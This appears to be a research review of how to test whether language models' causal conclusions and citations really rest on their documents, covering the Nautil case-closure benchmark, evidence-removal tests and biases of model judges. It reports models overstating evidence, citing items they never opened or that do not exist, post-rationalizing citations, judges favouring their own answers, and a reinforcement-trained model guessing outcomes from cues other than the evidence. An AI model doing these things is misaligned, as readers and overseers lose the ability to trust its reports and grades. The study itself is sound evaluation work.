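For the first three kinds, a language model split each official report into facts, analysis and conclusions. It turned the facts into separate items of evidence with neutral titles and withheld the analysis and conclusions. The model under test starts with a short brief, a few items and the titles of the others. It can request up to 12 items at a time for up to 15 turns, and it keeps notes on its hypotheses. The median case has 115 items and the largest has 682.

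The model must finish by marking the case closed or not closed. If it closes the case, it gives the cause and cites the evidence. Otherwise, it lists what is established and what is missing. The right decision depends on whether the official investigation determined the cause.

Server incidents have no official report, so GPT-6 Sol labeled which of them should close. When it investigated the test incidents again under the same conditions as the other models, it closed only 5 of the 39 it had labeled as ones that should close. Bi and colleagues therefore based their main results on the 64 test cases with official reports, of which 23 should close and 41 should stay open.

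They compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with nine billion parameters, and with two versions of Qwen3.5-9B that they had trained themselves. Nautil-SFT is Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on 545 example investigations. Nautil-RLVR is Nautil-SFT trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and receives rewards for good results. GPT-6 Sol wrote the example investigations with access to the official analysis. They also tested GPT-6 Sol without giving it that analysis.

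### An aircraft that would not climb

In one test case, a small aircraft twice failed to climb. On its third take-off it reached about 20 feet and hit trees. After the accident, a compression test found less than 50 psi in one engine cylinder and about 75 psi in the others. But nobody had supervised the test, investigators couldn't reach the examiner, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons, so the model should leave the cause open.

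The three models handled the weak cylinder differently:

- Qwen3.5-9B took the reading as a sign of a serious engine defect, named engine failure as the cause and closed the case.
- Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the failure to climb was consistent with reduced engine power and cited the compression test in support. It added that the reason for the low compression could not be determined, but it closed the case anyway.
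- Nautil-SFT left the case open. It wrote that a test without oversight did not establish an engine failure during this flight, and it pointed to the missing maintenance records.

Gemini's answer is better than its score suggests. The official report also concludes that the engine lost power and that nobody knows why. Gemini's mistake was to treat the loss of power as the end of the investigation, but it was asked only what had caused the incident, which doesn't specify how far back the explanation has to go. The bridge case is ambiguous in the same way, because the crack explains why the council closed the bridge but the cause of the crack is undetermined. An evaluator testing whether a model can leave a cause open has to make clear which cause the question is about.

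### Closing the right cases

Nautil's first test, closure accuracy, averages a model's success on the two kinds of case:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of determined cases closed + share of undetermined cases left open)

A model that closes every case, or none, scores 50% balanced accuracy. But a model can score well without reading the evidence, because the source of a case is a good clue to the right decision. The test set has 23 cases from the safety boards, 18 of them determined, and 41 from the other two sources, only five of them determined. A rule that closed every board case and left the rest open would close 18 of the 23 determined cases (78.3%) and leave open 36 of the 41 undetermined ones (87.8%), for a balanced accuracy of 83.0%.

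To close the loophole, Bi and colleagues also calculated balanced accuracy within each source and averaged the three results. The rule always makes the same decision within a source, so it scores exactly 50% on this measure.

| Model | Determined cases closed | Undetermined cases left open | Balanced accuracy | Within sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.2% | 18.7% | 49.9% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 58.5% | 79.3% | 77.0% |
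| Nautil-SFT | 44.9% | 93.5% | 69.2% | 60.4% |
| Nautil-RLVR | 81.2% | 85.4% | 83.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78.3% | 85.4% | 81.8% | 73.0% |
| Source-only rule | 78.3% | 87.8% | 83.0% | 50.0% |

Gemini closed 17 of the 41 undetermined cases, yet it has the highest within-source average because it also closed every case with a determined cause. But only two of the vehicle-defect cases have a determined cause, so a different decision on one of them would move a model's average by about eight points. The safety-board cases are the only source with a reasonable number of both determined and undetermined causes. On those cases, Nautil-RLVR scored 78.7% and Gemini 70.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

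### Taking the evidence away

Even within one source, a model could make the right decision for a bad reason. It might close cases out of habit, or leave a case open because the file is thin. The second test deals with this by changing the evidence in a case that should close. Bi and colleagues defined the "grounds" of a conclusion as the items that GPT-6 Sol had cited for it when it wrote the example investigation. They then made two versions of the file. One lacks the grounds, and the other, the control, lacks the same number of items that GPT-6 Sol had not cited. The measure is

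effect = closure rate without the grounds − closure rate in the control

The two files come from the same source and contain equally little evidence. If a model settles on a cause in the control but leaves the cause open in the other version, it must be responding to which evidence is missing.

In one vehicle-defect case, the official finding was that faulty electrical connectors could deactivate the side air bags. The grounds were a record of the manufacturer's campaign to repair the connectors and a set of crash tests with the side air bags disabled. When two unrelated items were removed, Nautil-SFT closed the case and cited the repair campaign. When the grounds were removed instead, it still had a record of 5,235 warranty claims for replacement parts, but it treated these as a sign of a possible component problem and left the case open. The untrained Qwen model closed the case on the warranty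 claims alone.

These are the results for the 23 determined cases with official reports:

| Model | Closed, control | Closed, grounds removed | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.8% | 87.0% | −5.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 92.8% | −7.2 |
| Nautil-SFT | 52.2% | 26.1% | −26.1 |
| Nautil-RLVR | 76.8% | 60.9% | −15.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 34.8% | −47.8 |

The effect can't be larger than the closure rate in the control, so it understates how strongly a cautious model responds. Nautil-SFT closed only about half of the control files, and removing the grounds eliminated half of those closures, compared with 7% of Gemini's. Nautil-SFT's closure rate fell as more of the grounds were removed, from 51% with complete files to 39% with two fifths of the grounds gone and 29% with three quarters gone. Gemini's rate stayed above 90% throughout.

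The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 23 cases. The 95% confidence interval for Nautil-SFT's effect runs from −43.5 to −8.7 points, and the interval for the difference between Nautil-SFT and Gemini just includes zero. GPT-6 Sol's figure probably makes it look better than it should, because the researchers removed exactly the evidence that GPT-6 Sol had earlier cited.

Some agents notice that the evidence is missing but give the same answer anyway. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) altered the biological data behind a set of research questions. Harmless edits, such as reordering and renaming genes, changed answers no more often than rerunning the same agent did. When the researchers removed the evidence for the right answer, agents based on Claude still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit, because they often reported that the data did not support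 an answer and then gave the original one. Answers followed the evidence in only 61% of runs when it was reversed.

A scorer that checks only the final answer would miss the agent's warning, and a hurried reader might miss it too. Gemini's answer about the aircraft is similar because it described the underlying reason as unknown and then treated the case as closed.

A system can also give an answer with a citation after the supporting evidence has been removed. In an example from *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), one document says that Mara Lin founded a museum, and another says that she was born in Bellhaven. When asked for the founder's birthplace without the second document, one system still answered "Bellhaven" and cited the first document, which doesn't mention it. Another system replied that the evidence identified the founder but did not give her birthplace.

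### Grading the conclusion

A model could make the right decision about closing a case and still write a bad conclusion. For Nautil's third test, a model judge compares the final answer with the official findings and works through a checklist:

- Is the initiating cause right?
- Does the causal chain match?
- Does the answer overstate its evidence?
- How large a share of its causal claims rest on cited items that the model had read and that really support them?
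- Does it address alternative explanations?

If the model left the case open, the judge also checks whether it named specific missing evidence, whether that evidence is absent from the file, and whether the official investigation gave that absence as its reason for leaving the case open.

GPT-6 Sol was the main judge, but it did not grade its own answers. It had also written the training examples, so Bi and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows both judges' results where available.

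| Model | Right cause (GPT-6 Sol) | Overstated (GPT-6 Sol / Sonnet 5) | Right and not overstated (GPT-6 Sol / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54% | 97% / 81% | 3% / 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84% | 91% / 55% | 9% / 42% |
| Nautil-SFT | 56% | 35% / 11% | 43% / 63% |
| Nautil-RLVR | 62% | 38% / 20% | 36% / 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | – | – / 5% | – / 86% |

Gemini was much better than the small models at finding the right cause, but according to GPT-6 Sol it overstated the evidence in nine out of ten answers. In an undetermined case, the right cause is presumably whatever the report did establish, such as the loss of engine power. Fine-tuning barely changed how often the small model found the cause. It mainly made the model's causal claims more cautious, raising the share with real support from 26% to 78%.

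An answer can identify the main cause correctly but overstate another link in the explanation. In another case, a man fell from a departing train after his coat caught in the closing door. Gemini, Qwen3.5-9B and Nautil-SFT all identified the trapped coat. But Gemini stated as fact that the contrast of the driver's monitor and the sunlight stopped the driver from seeing the passenger, though the records only suggested this. Qwen3.5-9B cited six items it had never opened, two of which did not exist. Nautil-SFT based its conclusion on the CCTV footage and the door tests, and left open what the driver had seen.

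Some of Nautil-SFT's improvement comes from making fewer causal claims. About 27% of its answers made no causal claim, and all of these left the case open. If none of them counted as overstated, nearly half of the remaining answers did. That rate is still far below Gemini's from the same judge, but it means that Nautil-SFT often overstates the evidence when it makes a causal claim.

The overstatement rates also depend heavily on the judge. When three judges graded the same 50 answers, GPT-6 Sol marked 70% as overstated, Grok 4.7 marked 72% and Claude Sonnet 5 marked 28%. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed on overstatement for only half of the answers, which is little better than chance given their different rates, but they agreed on whether the cause was right for 88%. All three judges found much less overstatement in the trained models than in the untrained ones, so the direction of the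 result seems reliable. Gemini's 91% is much less reliable, because it would be 55% with a different judge.

Bi and colleagues conclude that general capability does not bring the ability to judge when to close a case. Their evidence from Gemini supports this, but GPT-6 Sol is an exception. With the same prompt as the other models and no fine-tuning on these cases, it left 85% of the undetermined cases open. Claude Sonnet 5 judged that only 5% of GPT-6 Sol's answers overstated the evidence. GPT-6 Sol had some advantages, since the reference answers Claude Sonnet 5 used included GPT-6 Sol's earlier conclusions. But its decisions to leave cases open agreed with the official investigations, which its role as teacher doesn't easily explain. More likely, current models differ greatly in this ability.

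### What training gained and lost

The small model learned to leave the cause open from training examples in which the cause was undetermined. When Bi and colleagues left those examples out of the fine-tuning data, the resulting model never left a case open and overstated the evidence in 84% of its answers. Prompting the untrained model to keep a ledger of its hypotheses was no substitute for the examples, since it raised balanced accuracy only from 49.9% to 55.3%, and 95% of the answers still overstated the evidence. In Okumura's experiment on advice, by contrast, a one-line request was enough to make larger models cautious about causation.

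The ledger was useful in training, however. In each example investigation, it marked every hypothesis as open, favoured or weakened, and every change required cited evidence. A model trained on examples without the ledger was about as accurate, but removing the grounds lowered its closure rate by only 8.7 points, compared with 26.1 for the model trained with it. The difference was clear across all 62 cases in the removal test, which include server incidents, but less certain in the 23 with official reports.

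Nautil-SFT became too cautious and left more than half of the determined cases open. In one of these, an aircraft engine lost power soon after the pilot switched fuel tanks. The file showed that someone had left an unguarded valve in the wrong position, cutting off fuel from the new tank. Nautil-SFT misinterpreted the valve test and left the case open, whereas Gemini interpreted it correctly and closed the case with the right cause.

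Reinforcement learning corrected much of this caution. The reward, which used no judge, was +1 for correctly deciding whether to close a case and −1 for deciding wrongly, with deductions for faults such as citing an item the model had not read. The share of determined cases that the model closed rose from 45% to 81%, while the share of undetermined cases it left open fell only from 94% to 85%.

But the reward did not depend on why the model made its decision. The effect of removing the grounds shrank from 26.1 points to 15.9, and the share of answers that addressed alternative explanations fell from 38% to 17%. Nautil-RLVR seems to have become better at guessing which cases should close, partly by relying on something other than the evidence behind the conclusion.

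Rewarding good explanations directly made the decisions worse. With a judge's checklist score added to every reward, the model closed only 17% of the determined cases. Counting the checklist only when the decision was right prevented this, but balanced accuracy reached only 73.0%, compared with 83.3% for the simpler reward.

Both trained models were also poor at explaining what evidence was missing. Nautil-SFT named specific missing evidence in 32% of the cases it left open, while Gemini did so in all of them. In the bridge example, answering "the cause is unresolved" would be faithful to the documents, but it would be more useful to add that the engineer's report is only interim.

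Nautil-RLVR's results need some caution because the researchers chose that version partly by its performance on 22 of the 64 test cases. The training also may not carry over to other subjects. On 141 cases from new fields, including pipeline accidents and medical diagnoses, Nautil-RLVR's overall accuracy was 67.0%, against 50.6% for the untrained model, but within each field no model was clearly better than chance.

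### Citations added after the fact

Nautil tests whether a conclusion depends on evidence, but a reader usually sees only the answer and its citations, and can't tell from them whether the model post-rationalized, choosing a source to fit something it had written from memory. Wallat and colleagues point out that if the model used the cited document, changing the relevant information in it should change the answer or how the model arrives at it, and adding an irrelevant document should not change the citation.

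Their experiment with planted words, which used the second test, also varied the kind of passage that received the words. Khan and Bhuyan did the same when they repeated it. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage:

| Passage that received the planted words | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 12% | 2–11% |
| Relevant passage that the answer had not cited | 57% | 3–15% |
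| Passage that the answer had cited for something else | 55% | 11–20% |

The models and the ways of counting differ. Khan and Bhuyan also ran the same test without the planted words, as a control. It showed that, for the last row, counting every citation of the altered passage would be misleading. That count gives a rate between 79% and 90% with the planted words, but the rate without them is 100%, because the researchers chose passages that the answer already cited. The figures in the table therefore include only citations attached to the planted claim.

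Some of the moves may happen simply because the model is following the instruction to answer from the passages, since a passage does contain the words once the researchers have added them. This would be a serious problem in a test of causal claims. If someone added "corrosion cracked a girder" to the newspaper report in D2, D2 would state that link, and citing D2 for it would be correct.

Van Dort and Heuss avoided planted words by examining a model's internal workings. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied the activity of one internal component from the first run into the second, or the reverse, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation. When the question asked for the capital of Uganda, the model's internal activity seemed to reflect that "Uganda"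 appeared in both the document and the question, and this match strongly affected whether the model cited the document. Its internal state when it produced the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected.

Van Dort and Heuss also amplified the relevant components by a fifth, which restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were right. This suggests that partly separate processes determine what the model answers and whether it cites a source. However, they studied one small model, mostly with a single short document, and did not trace how it produced its answers, so they could not show how much the two processes overlap.

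A citation is therefore poor evidence that the model used the source. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment with altered dates, the four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they had answered from memory, about the same rate as for claims they had taken from the passages. A model can still follow its documents when it could have answered from memory. One model could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, and it still followed the altered passage for 191 of those.

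Asking a model which source it relied on doesn't establish whether its answer depended on that source. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) told models to write down what the retrieved text implied, what they believed, where the two conflicted and how they resolved the conflict. This made answers more accurate for Gemini 2.5 Flash and, by a smaller margin, for three Claude models. The researchers then corrupted the written reasoning to test whether the answers would change. Only Gemini's answers were highly sensitive to the corruption, so an orderly account of weighing the sources may have little to do with how a model reached its answer.

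### What removing evidence cannot show

If a model gives the same explanation after an evaluator removes a document, it may have ignored that document or found the same fact elsewhere. In the bridge case, D1 and D5 both mention corrosion, so a model that relied on both might not change its answer if the evaluator removes only one. The evaluator has to remove both at once to test whether the answer depends on them.

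Such overlaps are common. In Nautil, Bi and colleagues flagged removed items whose content might appear elsewhere in the file, and only 20 of the 62 cases had no flagged items. Half of those 20 were server incidents. Across the 20, Nautil-SFT's closure rate still fell by 23.3 points relative to the control, but Nautil-RLVR's fell by only 5.0 points. A model might also find other evidence that is sufficient to close the case, and closing it would then be reasonable.

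Traces of the original answer left in an altered document can distort the results. Abbas and colleagues at first changed dates in the text of passages but not in their titles, so a model could read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Their method wrongly counted answers taken from these titles as answers from memory. Changing the titles too, and excluding questions that gave away the original value, reduced one model's measured rate of answering from memory from 18.7% to 8.2%.

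They argue that changing a fact is more informative than deleting it. Deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer, and the model may fill the gap from memory or from another passage. Changing the fact makes the model choose between two values. They also tested how well deletion identifies claims that came from memory, measuring how much less likely an answer became when they removed a passage. The method scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the bridge, an evaluator could change the council's stated reason in D3 from a crack to a flood, and alter D5 to match. If the model still gave a crack as the cause, it could not have taken that from the documents.

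But altered evidence can look suspicious. In about a quarter of its records, the largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested repeated the altered date and then flagged that the source seemed wrong. Flagging an implausible source is sensible, so a test shouldn't penalise it.

The prompt's instructions also affect how closely a model follows its documents. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed one statement in a document so that it supported a wrong answer, then counted how often models dropped an answer they had got right without any documents. Models adopted the false answer more often when the prompt told them to treat the documents as the main source of truth than when it allowed them to use their own knowledge. Averaged over 15 systems, the difference was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the question set. Results from removal tests are therefore comparable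 only if the prompts are equally strict about following the documents. The experiment also shows that a model can give a wrong answer because it depends on its evidence.

Before running a removal test, an evaluator can work out what a faithful answer should say without each document:

| Removed | What a faithful answer could still say |
|---|---|
| D1 (inspection) | The engineer considers corrosion and impact possible causes of the crack, but there is no record of an inspection. |
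| D2 (newspaper) | The engineer considers an impact possible, but no document mentions a lorry. |
| D3 (council notice) | There is a crack, but no document gives the reason for the closure. |
| D4 (union letter) | The same explanation of the crack and the closure as before. |
| D5 (engineer's report) | Staff found a crack, and no document says what might have caused it. |

The row for D4, the union's letter, shows why a removal test can't replace a check of each causal link. The original answer attributed the corrosion to the budget cut. Without D4, the system would probably stop mentioning the cut, and an evaluator might conclude that the explanation had depended on the evidence. The mention of the cut did depend on D4, but no document linked the cut to the corrosion, so removing a document could not expose that link as unsupported.

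## What does a full check look like, and how reliable are its judges?

A full check has to combine several tests, because removing documents cannot expose an unsupported link, and grading the links cannot reveal that an answer left out the lorry. The procedure below combines parts that researchers have published separately, and nobody has tested them together. The checklist that Bi and colleagues used comes closest, but their judge compared each answer with an official investigation's finding, whereas someone checking an ordinary answer has only the documents.

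1. Before reading the answer, read the documents and list the possible causes they support.
2. List the events in the answer and, separately, its causal links, including those that rest on a single "so".
3. Grade each link against all the documents on the five-grade scale, and copy out the passage that supports it. Like the logic stage in L-Face4RAG, this step looks at the connection apart from the facts it joins.
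4. For each link with some support, compare the answer's wording with the source's.
5. Compare the answer with the list of causes from step 1.
6. Remove a document that the explanation relies on and ask again, several times. As a control, do the same with a document that it doesn't rely on.
7. Record whether the answer says what the documents leave open.

For the bridge answer, the document to remove is D1, because it is the only one that establishes any corrosion. The engineer in D5 merely considers corrosion possible. Suppose that the system, asked again without D1, still replies that the budget cut led to corrosion and the corrosion cracked a girder, and that it replies the same way in a control without D2, the newspaper report. The results would then be:

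| Check | Finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Events | The documents support the budget cut, the corrosion, the crack and the closure | 4 of 4 |
| Links with any support | D3 states that the crack led to the closure, D5 suggests that corrosion caused the crack, and no document links the cut to the corrosion | 2 of 3 |
| Strength of those links | The first matches D3, but the second is stronger than D5 | 1 of 2 |
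| Rival coverage | The answer omits the lorry | 0 of 1 |
| Removal of D1 (invented result) | The answer still presents corrosion as established | Fail |
| Open question | The answer doesn't say that the cause of the crack is undetermined | Fail |

The removal result wouldn't show where the claim about corrosion came from. The system might have read too much into D5 or relied on general knowledge about neglected bridges. Another run with both D1 and D5 removed would help distinguish these possibilities.

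### Why the scores should stay separate

It is tempting to average the table into one number. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) does something similar for whole reports. A model judge gives each pair of claim and source 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, and one of the two measures is the mean. On that scale, the bridge answer's seven claims would score

(5 × 1 + 0 − 1) / 7 = 0.57

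Another answer could score the same 0.57 with four fully supported claims and three that each contain a small unsupported detail. A reader would want to know which of the two answers had invented a cause, and the score doesn't show that.

Bi and colleagues averaged their checklist into a conclusion score, and Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.55) and the small fine-tuned model Nautil-SFT (0.58) scored nearly the same, even though Gemini found the right cause far more often and Nautil-SFT overstated its evidence far less often. Separate scores would show which fault to correct in each model.

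### An answer that passes

A corrected answer might read:

"The council closed the bridge because its staff found a crack in a girder [D3]. In an interim report in April, an engineer had not determined its cause and considered both corrosion and impact possible [D5]. An inspector had found corrosion on two girders in January but judged the bridge safe [D1], and a newspaper reported on 3 March that a lorry had struck the bridge [D2]. A trade union said the council cut the maintenance budget two years earlier [D4], but none of these documents links the cut to the corrosion or the crack."

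The link in D3 is the only causal link stated as fact in this answer, and its rival coverage is 2 of 2. The removal test doesn't apply because it tests systems, and a person wrote this text.

The explanation would also pass if it left out the budget cut. Mentioning the cut is useful to someone who has heard the union's argument, and the final clause should stop most readers from taking it for a cause. However, a checker that reads only D4 can't confirm that clause, because it is a claim about all five documents.

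### How well people agree about causes

People agree much more about causal links when the source leaves them less to decide. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), a second annotator copied 37 causal diagrams that the source papers had already drawn. The annotator missed 22 of the 879 arrows and added five that weren't there, and Cohen's kappa was 0.99. For *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026), two raters had to find causal links in sentences, counting a link only if the text stated it as a fact. Their kappa was about 0.70.

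Annotators for *PubMedCausal* (2026), a collection of biomedical texts, agreed 90% of the time on whether there was a causal relation, but kappa was only 0.48. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement. If both annotators found causes equally often, each would have marked about 11% of the items, and the other would have marked only about half of those. The annotators for Task 12, who judged direct causes across whole collections of news reports, had a similar level of agreement on a different measure (an alpha of 0.51).

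These projects differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but it supports asking graders what the documents say rather than what probably happened. Koupaee and colleagues raised agreement in another way. Their annotators disagreed widely about how likely one event was to lead to another, but agreed more once the researchers added a chain of explanation. This method is poorly suited to checking an AI's answer, because a fluent explanation might persuade every grader to accept the same mistake.

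Some disagreements between annotators come from oversights. *ClimateCause* (2026), which covers causal relations in climate reports, first checks for links that one annotator missed but had marked in similar passages, and for breaches of the guidelines. Only the remaining disputes go to a third annotator and a majority vote.

Experts can also be wrong when nobody disagrees with them. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and some of these contained planted errors, such as a cause swapped with its effect. The experts knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but they got only 60.8% of them right. Since four in five of the test claims were unsupported, the experts must have accepted many unsupported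 claims.

The experts did much better when they judged disputes. An AI agent challenged the existing verdicts with evidence, and the experts decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. Part of the gain must be due to the agents, which had done the searching. The task was also harder than checking source faithfulness, because the experts had to consult the wider scientific literature.

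### Do model judges agree with people?

The largest comparison concerns support in general. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had people and GPT-4o decide whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. When people chose a label without seeing GPT-4o's, the labels matched on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. On other topics, where people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, 72% matched. Some of that rise probably comes from people deferring to the label.

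GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges. It found no support in 18% of the pairs that people judged from scratch, while people found none in 35%. But it isn't clear that the people were right. Another person re-examined 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original human judges (0.07), though agreement was low in both cases.

The middle grade, "partial support", is a particular problem for causal explanations. A sentence with an invented causal link between two real events would get this grade, but so would a sentence with a wrong date. Two judges could therefore agree on the grade without either having noticed the causal link.

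GPT-4o is an old model, but newer judges still disagree about some parts of a causal check. The three judges that Bi and colleagues compared agreed well on whether the cause was right, but Claude Sonnet 5 found much less overstatement than the other two. They agreed only moderately on whether an answer addressed alternative explanations, with kappas between 0.38 and 0.49. Human review is therefore more useful for checking the strength of claims and looking for missing alternative explanations than for checking whether the main cause is right.

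### Judges that favour their own answers

A model judge may also be too kind to its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this for judges that mark one criterion at a time as met or not met, as in the procedure above. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and calculated

self-preference = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

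A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, where running the code shows whether it works, eight of 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. Most of these were between 1.2 and 2.2, but GPT-5's was 20. On a benchmark of medical advice, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, and several judges had ratios below 1, meaning they were harder on their own answers.

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts right, so its figure of 20 does not necessarily show extreme favouritism. It passed very few of other models' failed solutions, so passing even a modest number of its own would produce a high ratio. It may also have misread a problem in the same way when solving it and when judging the solution. A shared misreading is just as harmful in a causal check. A model that linked the budget cut to the corrosion because neglected steel rusts could easily accept the link for the same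 reason when judging.

The judge should therefore come from a different family of models than the writer. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. They also found that self-preference was worst on criteria where judges disagreed, and that dropping those criteria reduced it. A causal check can't drop the question of whether a link has support, but a person can decide the cases where judges disagree.

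### Grades that come before their reasons

Asking a judge to explain its grade may not be much of a safeguard, because the judge may choose the grade first and find reasons afterwards. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with five small open models. In most of the experiments, a judge compared two summaries that said the same thing in different words. The researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other by an older program, then swapped or removed the labels. The summaries stayed the same, so a good judge shouldn't have changed its verdict or its reasons.

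When the judges first saw false labels and then the true ones, they changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. The researchers also report that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the two versions. But two texts with nothing in common would score only about 0.5 under their formula, so something is probably wrong with the measurement.

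To fix this, the researchers had the judge write notes with quotations and locked the notes before it scored. The share of verdicts that changed when the labels were swapped fell to between 5% and 22%. Part of the drop may be because the judges now declared most pairs a tie, which they had almost never done before, and swapping labels gives a judge little reason to abandon a tie. A list of criteria without fixed notes was no substitute. When the researchers padded one summary with repetition, judges with such a list shifted towards that summary more than judges with no list.

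Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and report no confidence intervals, so the size of the benefit for other judges is unknown. But the remedy takes little extra work and suits causal links well. Before grading the link from the budget cut to the corrosion, a judge would have to quote a passage that connects the two, and there is no such passage.

### Measuring a judge's errors

One way to estimate how often a judge is wrong is to plant errors, as in Face4RAG. The evaluator takes explanations that people have already checked, joins two supported events in some of them with an unsupported "so", and mixes these with untouched ones. The share of planted links that the judge passes is its miss rate, and the share of sound links that it rejects is its false-alarm rate. The evaluator needs both rates, because a judge that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. With 100 planted links,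 a measured miss rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Suppose that three judges each miss 30% of unsupported links. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

or about 22%. If they all miss the same links, the vote still misses 30%. Judges that share the same background knowledge will be closer to the second case, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable than it is.

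Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so people should also grade a random sample of real links without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include links that the judge passed, since those are where its misses are. Here is an invented example with 500 links:

| | Judge passed | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All links | 400 | 100 |
| Links that people graded | 100 | 50 |
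| Unsupported, according to people | 5 | 35 |
| Estimate for all links | 20 | 70 |

About 90 of the 500 links are unsupported, and the judge caught 70 of them, or 78%. It also rejected about 30 supported links. These estimates depend on the human graders being right, so at least two people should grade each link independently.

### How much work is a full check?

Most of the work is reading. If n people each read D documents, and then compare each of L links with the d documents that might bear on it, the time is roughly

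n × (D × reading time + L × d × grading time)

If two people each take three minutes to read a document and one minute to compare a link with it, checking the bridge answer's three links against five documents would take 2 × (5 × 3 + 3 × 5 × 1) = 60 minutes of their combined time. Reading six answers from the removal test and its control might add another 12, bringing the total for this one sentence to 72 minutes.

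A research agent's report might have 40 causal links and 60 documents. Suppose it takes ten minutes to read a document and two minutes to make each comparison. Two people who each did the full check would need about 31 hours between them if only four documents bore on each link, and 180 hours if they compared every link with every document. These times are guesses, but they suggest that the most time is saved by indexing who says what about which cause during the first reading. Grading only a sample of the links saves less, because someone must still read all the documents to list the rivals.

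Model judges are far cheaper than human ones. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) puts the cost of one round of quality scoring at $77.81 with models and an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 with people. A sensible check would have models grade every link, while people list the rival explanations, grade a blind sample, and settle the links that the models disagree on or that the main conclusion depends on.

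### Audit trails for research agents

An agent could also save its readers some of this work by recording where each claim came from. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose that research agents build this record as they write, in the form of a graph that links source passages to reasoning steps, and those steps to the report's claims. Each link would have a type: supports, contradicts, refines or prerequisite. The graph is meant to let readers see how the agent weighed conflicting evidence and whether it considered other interpretations, which ordinary search logs don't show.

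They propose four measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to sources |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source entails the claim |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim |

In the graph for the bridge answer, the link from the budget cut to the corrosion would appear as a step of the agent's own reasoning between D4 and D1, so a reader could see at once that neither document contained it.

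The measures would be less help. The link has a path back to two sources, so it could count towards full coverage. Soundness would catch the link only if the agent recorded it as a claim, and none of the connection types means "causes". Because soundness tests one source at a time, it would also reject a link that two documents entail together. Leaving out the lorry wouldn't lower any score. A lorry strike and corrosion don't contradict each other, so there is no conflict to report, and no measure counts the alternatives an agent considered.

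Rasheed and colleagues support their proposal with an argument and one worked example, but they did not build or test an agent that follows it. To the objection that such graphs would be slow and expensive, they reply that later corrections cost more, but they did not measure either cost. The example is also unclear, because they explain its soundness score of 0.25 once as a share of citations and once as a share of claims.

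A more basic problem is that the agent would write the record itself, and Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model's written reasoning may have little effect on its answer. Researchers could test whether the record matters by altering a step in it and seeing whether the conclusion changes. They could also plant unsupported causal links in reports and time how long readers take to find them with and without the record.
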